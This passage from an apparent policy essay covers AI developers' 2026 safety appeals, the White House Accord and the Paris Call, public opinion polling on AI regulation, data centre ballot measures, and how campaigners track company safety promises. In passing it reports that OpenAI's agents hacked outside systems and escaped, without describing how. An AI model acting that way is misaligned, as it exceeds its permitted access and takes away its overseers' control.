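Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the resignation made safety concerns mainstream and so made people more receptive to Amodei's essay four days later. That seems likely. But Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the resignation may have affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their views.

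Other groups were competing for the same attention. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by a coalition in March, called for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In late July, most of the large technology companies signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed.

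These endorsers are attention groups that can speak to their own members. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the employees' statement, but neither has a membership comparable to that of a teachers' union. The developers relied mostly on X, essays and the press, which tend to reach people who already follow the subject.

### Political spending

Some developers and their investors also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. In November 2025 a linked non-profit announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such a policy. The New York Times reported that by February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

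In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing group, had raised more than six times that amount.

All these campaigns made a definite request, which was to vote, but they concerned who should make AI law and how strict it should be. Some of the advertising hardly mentioned AI. One advertisement against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, attacked his past work for the software company Palantir. Voters learned nothing from it about how developers test their models or whether they keep their promises.

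### The White House Accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control in the one-page accord. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for threats involving hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

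The accord also contains no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". America's nuclear operators reasoned in the same way, but they supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by inspecting one another's plants. The accord gives Google no comparable way to inspect Meta, and Meta's auditor reports to Meta's board.

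The accord also did not name anyone to enforce it. Trump told reporters that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force could publicise a broken promise, but the accord provides no stronger means of enforcement.

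Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. Compliance may therefore have required little extra from them, at least at first. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord's text supports both views, because the signatories wrote that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

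On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Reporters, and presumably people inside the company, had uncovered the kind of failure that the accord leaves auditors and directors to find, without requiring them to tell the public.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that one stated purpose of the accord was to increase customers' and the public's confidence that advanced AI works safely. The public had no role beyond approving of the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Trump did not ask customers to avoid their companies.

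The government did need the public's cooperation on a related issue, because residents across the country were opposing new data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI requires. Trump said at the same event that the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or to take steps to reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular". On 3 November, five weeks after the meeting, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire. If the meeting was partly meant to win over these communities, it had not yet done so.

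Trump's language about risk continued to change. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His position on regulation had changed much less than his language, so a company that broke the accord still had little reason to expect a new federal rule.

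### The Paris Call

President Macron of France took a similar initiative on 9 November, meeting about fifty politicians, executives and researchers, mostly by video link. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

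Some governments took part in the meeting without signing. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined it. Neither Britain nor Japan is among the six countries that dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* lists, citing the French presidency, although Global News counted Japan as an endorser. The European Union, which has its own AI law, had no official representative on the list of participants.

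The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build ways to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers to report serious risks.

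A public repository would be more useful to outsiders than anything in the White House Accord. Journalists and corporate customers could use it to compare developers and see which had published nothing. But Libnanews pointed out in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text itself, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

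### Three objections

Karpf's point about Anthropic's share sale is an example of a common objection, that these appeals serve the companies that make them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide the standards and the speed of progress, protected by a waiver from competition law. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation written for an industry's own benefit.

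Amodei replied that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", and Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, too late for the announcement to help sell them in the offering. Coxon, who made the harshest public criticism, had given up his shares. None of this establishes the executives' motives.

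The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A company that admits evaluators or delays its own training bears the burden itself, so its rivals have little to complain about. But a limit agreed among the leading developers could stop anyone from overtaking them, even if it also made AI safer. Embedding evaluators does not resolve Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules.

Another complaint is that the appeals contain no definite request to the public, which is largely true. The employees addressed the US government, and Amodei addressed other companies and governments. He wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used and that pacing would leave more time for public debate, but he did not explain how readers could take part.

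Developers' recruits can arguably do more than the general public to promote safety practices, and Amodei described how in his second essay. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He wrote that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

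This request is specific, and it is addressed to people who have something developers want. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, which gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. He also argues that a competition to adopt the best practices is a bad trade if Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and the best practices are still inadequate.

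Most customers can't do what the recruits do, and neither the accord nor the essays gave them a simple way to tell which companies had kept their promises.

The third objection is that a slowdown would help China. Trump described the competition as a race with no second place and saw little reason to cooperate: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute accepts that a slowdown is possible in theory but considers the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic".

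In response, Amodei proposed combining a slower pace with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared the slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack. Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. Coxon thought companies were using an excessive fear of China to justify moving faster.

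The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* made the opposite accusation, that Amodei's plan was meant to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since the plan includes restrictions on chips. Those restrictions make Chinese cooperation less likely, though the plan's last step depends on that cooperation. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which is far less than an agreed speed limit.

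A slowdown would help China more the longer it lasted and the smaller the American lead. Alberto thinks that Chinese developers are too far behind for a slowdown to threaten that lead, while Axios reported that open models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap. A six-week delay carries little risk on either view. The extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety research would be much riskier unless China slowed down too.

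### Mobilisation or inside access

| Appeal in 2026 | Main audience | What the speakers wanted from it | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, 28 July | US government | Support for developing tools to slow AI | Inside access, with publicity |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | AI researchers | Second thoughts about their work | Outside initiative |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Rival developers and governments | Evaluators in every company, then joint limits | Mobilisation of an industry |
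| White House Accord, 29 September | Customers and the general public | Confidence in AI | Mobilisation, with no task for the public |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments and developers | Signatures and shared standards | Mobilisation of governments and developers |
| Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals, 30 November | Legislators and rival developers | A law and agreed limits | Inside access, with publicity |

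The clearest case of inside access came a week after the employees' statement. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Within the same eight days, OpenAI and Anthropic were appealing to the government in public and negotiating with it in private.

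The inside access model does not explain why companies with such access published anything. Schattschneider argued that the losing side widens a dispute, so the executives may have gone public because private persuasion had failed. Altman had raised pacing with the White House by late July, but in September Trump still refused to support a slowdown. Seventeen days after Amodei asked for embedded evaluators, Trump signed an accord that included outside evaluators of some kind, though the agent incidents and the coming elections would also have pushed him that way.

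Amodei's first essay is closer to mobilisation because Anthropic had already adopted the policy and needed others to do the same. But those others were only a handful of companies, and OpenAI agreed without any visible campaign by its customers. The White House Accord is the closest in form to the Blue Eagle campaign, since leaders settled the terms and the president then announced them to the country. However, Trump only posted the document on Truth Social, with no emblem for signatories or pledge for households.

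## What the public thinks of voluntary commitments

An issue reaches the public agenda when people know about it, want action on it and think it is the government's business. In polls taken in 2026, most Americans wanted action on AI safety and thought it was the government's business, but whether they knew about it depended on what exactly the polls asked if they had heard of.

### What people have heard

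Most Americans know about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March. Of these, 78 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67 per cent had used it at least a few times in the previous month.

The developers' appeals also seem to have reached many people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's first essay. In the poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

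Questions that test knowledge give different results. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to pick out face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (fabricated pictures or recordings) as a feared consequence of AI. Only about 23 per cent got all three right. The survey was done in December 2025, before the year's biggest AI news.

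Six months later, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight reports that 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. People who can't answer that question are unlikely to know what Anthropic has promised in its safety framework. The danger is on the public agenda, but probably only people who follow the issue closely know the commitments in detail.

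### Whether AI should slow down

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls with margins of error of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
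| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop AI research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
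| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The lowest figure, 55 per cent, comes from a CBS poll, and the highest, 77 per cent, from a Quinnipiac poll taken about a week apart from it. Both offered "stop" and "slow down" as answers, but Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to each. Support for "slow down" was similar, at 43 per cent in the CBS poll and 47 per cent in Quinnipiac's. "Stop" drew 12 per cent in the CBS poll and 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's, which accounts for 18 of the 22 points between the totals.

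A temporary stop with a stated purpose is easier to support than an open-ended one, and Quinnipiac's wording also implies that nobody has evaluated the systems yet. The pollsters also used different methods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

Respondents in the other three polls were asked only whether AI was moving too fast, and someone can think so and still oppose a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans want the United States to develop AI faster than China, although more want to slow AI down than to keep the current pace. The CBS question is the most relevant to a company that promises to delay its models, because respondents were asked what companies should do without being given a reason. A majority supported slowing or stopping, but only 41 per cent of Republicans did.

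There is little sign that the summer's appeals made more people worried about the speed of AI development. According to YouGov (2026), 71 per cent of Americans said in early May that AI was moving too fast. A similar question in October also produced 71 per cent. The employees' statement, the escape of OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls.

At the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the gap between the parties had grown to 23 points. The October figures cover only registered voters, which may account for some of the change. But Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown in September, and Democratic candidates were attacking him for it. A developer that asks for a slower pace is now taking a position that many voters associate with one party.

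### Whether it is the government's business

There is more agreement that the government should act. The AP-NORC poll, published in October, found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the Annenberg survey, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans.

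Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. It also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Both Quinnipiac and AP-NORC finished interviewing before Trump and the executives signed the White House Accord on 29 September, so neither poll measures the public's reaction to it.

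People want the government to regulate AI but don't have much faith that it can. In a Pew survey described in University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. About four in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the subject.

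Public opinion leaves some room for voluntary commitments. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to write rules for AI developers and 53 per cent wanted companies to write a shared set together, so many people evidently wanted both. Only 16 per cent thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, which is how most safety frameworks are written.

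### Voluntary or compulsory

Those questions did not ask people to choose between voluntary commitments and legal requirements. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to make that choice on 10 and 11 June. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models, 22 per cent preferred voluntary review, and 13 per cent were unsure. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62 per cent to 24.

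The results should be read with some caution because the sponsor has a position on the issue and wrote the questions. It also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. But it presented each option with the strongest objection to it, and YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. The margin is also too wide for a modest bias to reverse. Among voters aged 18 to 34, however, only 50 per cent preferred required review.

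Lundgren and Tallberg's study, published in July 2026, provides a check by researchers who are not running a campaign. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Because of this randomness, if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature must be the reason. The method suits subjects on which people hold several preferences, since it measures how much each one matters relative to the others.

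In this experiment, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

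Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56 per cent of the time against 44. Having governments rather than firms develop the rules had an effect of roughly 3 points.

These figures are somewhat lower than a direct comparison would give, because the two proposals in a pair shared any given feature about 43 per cent of the time. Without those pairs, respondents would favour safety over innovation by roughly 61 to 39, and governments over firms by only about 53 to 47.

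That is much closer than the AI Policy Institute's 62 to 24. Part of the difference comes from geography. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. The rest probably comes from the method. Voters asked only who should lead on standards will usually pick the government, but they may care much less about this when they are also judging a proposal's purpose. On average, respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so they did not reject rules written by companies.

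The experiment is also limited as evidence on voluntary commitments because it varied who would develop the rules, which is not quite the same as whether companies would have to obey them. It also did not cover testing the most capable models for severe risks. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms as developers of rules for the workplace, where firms themselves mostly run the technology.

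People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for government over firms that was 8.6 points stronger than among people with none of these, but their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. The attentive public probably includes many such people, so those most likely to read a safety framework may also be the hardest to satisfy with rules that a company wrote for itself.

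Many people have not decided whom they want in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the RAND Corporation in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at six or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were the most popular of the named options. A poll that offers only government or companies as answers cannot show this uncertainty or the support for partnerships.

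### Trust in the companies

If people care more about a rule's purpose than about its author, a company could win them over by showing that its rules are meant to protect the public. Few people currently believe this. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 per cent of respondents thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9 per cent mainly to protect the public, and 15 per cent both equally. The remaining third did not know. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 per cent would give the government the final say and 16 per cent the company.

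Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes to AI, including how businesses use it, had cooled after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

Low trust can give a company a reason to make promises, as it did for the chemical industry after Bhopal, but a company that people already distrust has less reputation to lose when it breaks one. Quinnipiac and Verasight asked about AI companies as a group, so the answers do not show whether a developer with a better safety record gets any credit for it.

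### What people do about it

People can tell a pollster their opinion without giving anything up. AI safety does much better in opinion polls than on salience, which is how much an issue weighs when people vote or buy.

Worried people have not stopped using AI. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, even though majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Family planning programmes in the 1960s encountered the same gap between attitudes and practice. However, these figures only count users, so they would not show whether customers had switched developers because of safety records.

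AI mattered in the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 per cent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). A voter can call many issues major, so these figures do not show how data centres ranked. CBS News concluded from its own exit poll that they were not the most crucial issue (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Just before the election, Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

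### From loss of control to electricity bills

Voters in ten states also decided directly on 41 local data centre measures on 3 November, and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. That makes this a case of the outside initiative model. The campaigners had little money, and one group on their side estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

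The executives and researchers who spoke out during the summer had warned that people might lose control of AI, but the ballot measures dealt with other issues. Many capped a site's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts, partly out of concern for household rates. Others restricted the size of buildings, paused approvals for a period such as 180 days or gave residents a say in projects. These rules can slow construction, but they do not affect how a developer tests its models.

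Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said in a Capital B story that Mother Jones republished that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found that people in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas were worried about electric bills and the power grid.

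In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed having data centres built in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists the reasons people gave in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15, a broad distrust of AI and its industry at 13, and utility costs at 10.

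New people had taken up the issue and redefined it, as happened with nuclear power in Baumgartner and Jones's account. Local opposition to data centres also had separate origins, including a campaign by Black-led groups in Memphis against pollution from xAI's facility. So the November votes may reflect two issues merging as much as one being redefined. Data centres are the only part of the AI industry that many voters can see, and opposing one gives them something definite to do about the industry.

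Worry about AI in general is still part of local opposition to data centres. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres in their communities. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred a local ban when the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety requirements and job protections. Because these measures were offered together, the survey can't show which of them changed people's minds, but the result suggests that some opponents of data centres would accept rules on AI instead of a ban.

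### What a company asking for support faces

A developer that seeks public backing for its safety commitments needs to persuade people that the commitments are a good response to the danger, not that the danger exists. Its word alone will not persuade them, because three-quarters of them distrust the industry's leaders.

Outside checking is more promising. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, and 89 per cent of Verasight's respondents supported independent review of the most powerful ones. Embedded evaluators, or the test results promised in the Paris Call, would give people part of what they want.

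But Verasight asked about *requiring* independent review. A company that convinces people outside testing is valuable gives them a reason to want it from every developer, including those that would never volunteer. This suits a company that wants its rivals bound by law. Far fewer people are likely to support a company that hopes its promises will make a law unnecessary, since only 22 per cent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred review to stay voluntary.

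## How campaigners hold AI companies to their promises, and what has changed

Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot will ever check whether the developer kept its promises, but some campaign groups, academics and reporters do, and they publish what they find. None of them can punish a company, so they depend on customers, employees, investors or politicians caring about the findings.

### From promise to complaint

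Campaigners have less to argue when a company has already published a promise. Normally, if they want a developer to publish its safety tests, they have to explain why it should. If the developer has already promised to, they only have to show that it hasn't. To show this, someone searches the company's documents or rates its conduct, then publicises any breach they find. In the condition for keeping a promise, the search raises d, the chance that someone discovers a breach, and the publicity raises R, the company's loss from public reaction.

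Each step can fail. If the wording is vague, the company can say that it kept the promise. If the evidence is secret, as it largely is for the security of model weights, outsiders can't check whether it did. If the company rewrites the promise, the new version may allow conduct that would have been a breach a year earlier. Complaints of this kind also fall mainly on the companies that promised most, because a developer that promised little is hard to accuse of breaking a promise.

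### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without publishing any account of its safety tests. Google had signed the Seoul commitments the year before, agreeing to report publicly on its risk assessments and explain how governments and other outsiders take part in them. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, when the full version came out. But Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

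Fortune (2025) reported that Google would not answer direct questions about whether it had submitted the model to British or American government testers. The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

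PauseAI collected these dates in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The group wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI development until developers can show it is safe. On 30 June it demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) called this the group's biggest protest yet. The group wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders had tested each model, and when.

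On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter with much the same demands, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) quoted Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

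PauseAI accused Google of breaking two commitments, and the second accusation is stronger. The first commitment was to assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests before the release, and PauseAI claimed only that the company had violated the spirit of this commitment. The second commitment was to explain how outsiders take part. Google at first declined to answer a plain question about this, then answered five months after the release. The commitment sets no deadline, and no body has the authority to rule on whether five months is too long.

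Google did better in November 2025 with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card and a separate report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outside testers found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but refers to them only as "third party evaluator(s)". The testers used an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three private firms as partners that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

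PauseAI's British branch points out in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the government institute received Gemini 3 Pro before its release, a couple of months after the letter. This early access is the most important change on the campaigners' list, and they had asked for it. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and Google had revised its safety framework in September. The letter, the rules or the revised framework could have led to fuller reports and earlier testing.

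### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The Gemini dispute concerned one model. In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024.

The researchers turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To score a point, the company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by 31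 December 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, although it had only five months to publish anything.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Companies that generate neither scored points automatically |
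| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the commitment lists |
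| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. Its detailed scores give the company full marks for protecting model weights, which makes the average 23 per cent, but its abstract lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. Companies scored lowest in this area on either figure.

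The high score for labelling is misleading. Half of the companies had no models that generate sound or pictures, so they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still better than for any other commitment. Many of them already followed an industry standard for labelling, so this promise may have required little extra work.

The low score for protecting model weights is also hard to interpret. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it publicly, but if it said nothing, the researchers would have given it the same zero as a company with no security. They reply that for each question on the subject, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

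Throughout the study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish any, so some scores may be too low. Others may be generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitment says only that companies will work on "protecting children", so it is hard to say what would break it.

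The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined two months later. The commitments were written with large developers in mind, and some of the later signatories barely develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased model weights hardly applies to them. The higher scores should therefore not be credited to forum membership or early signing.

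The study also does not show whether signing changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments or for companies that did not sign. Their search covered conduct from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, so a company could score a point for something it had done before signing. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, though it decides for itself which actions count.

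The scores are now almost two years old. Cooperation with government has since improved, because all five major American developers now take part in the US Commerce Department's testing. Public reporting got worse in several cases during 2025. Besides the Gemini delay, Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for its GPT-4.1 model, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one.

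### The AI Safety Index

The study of the White House commitments was done only once, so companies that scored badly did not face a second edition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, rates developers about every six months and openly aims to create "reputational pressure" on them. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies.

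The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it treats whistleblowers. They relied on public documents and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ to F, against a fixed standard rather than against one another. The experts chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

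| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved and four did worse. If reputational pressure were having a strong effect, most grades should have risen. But the comparison is rough because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert on the panel was new.

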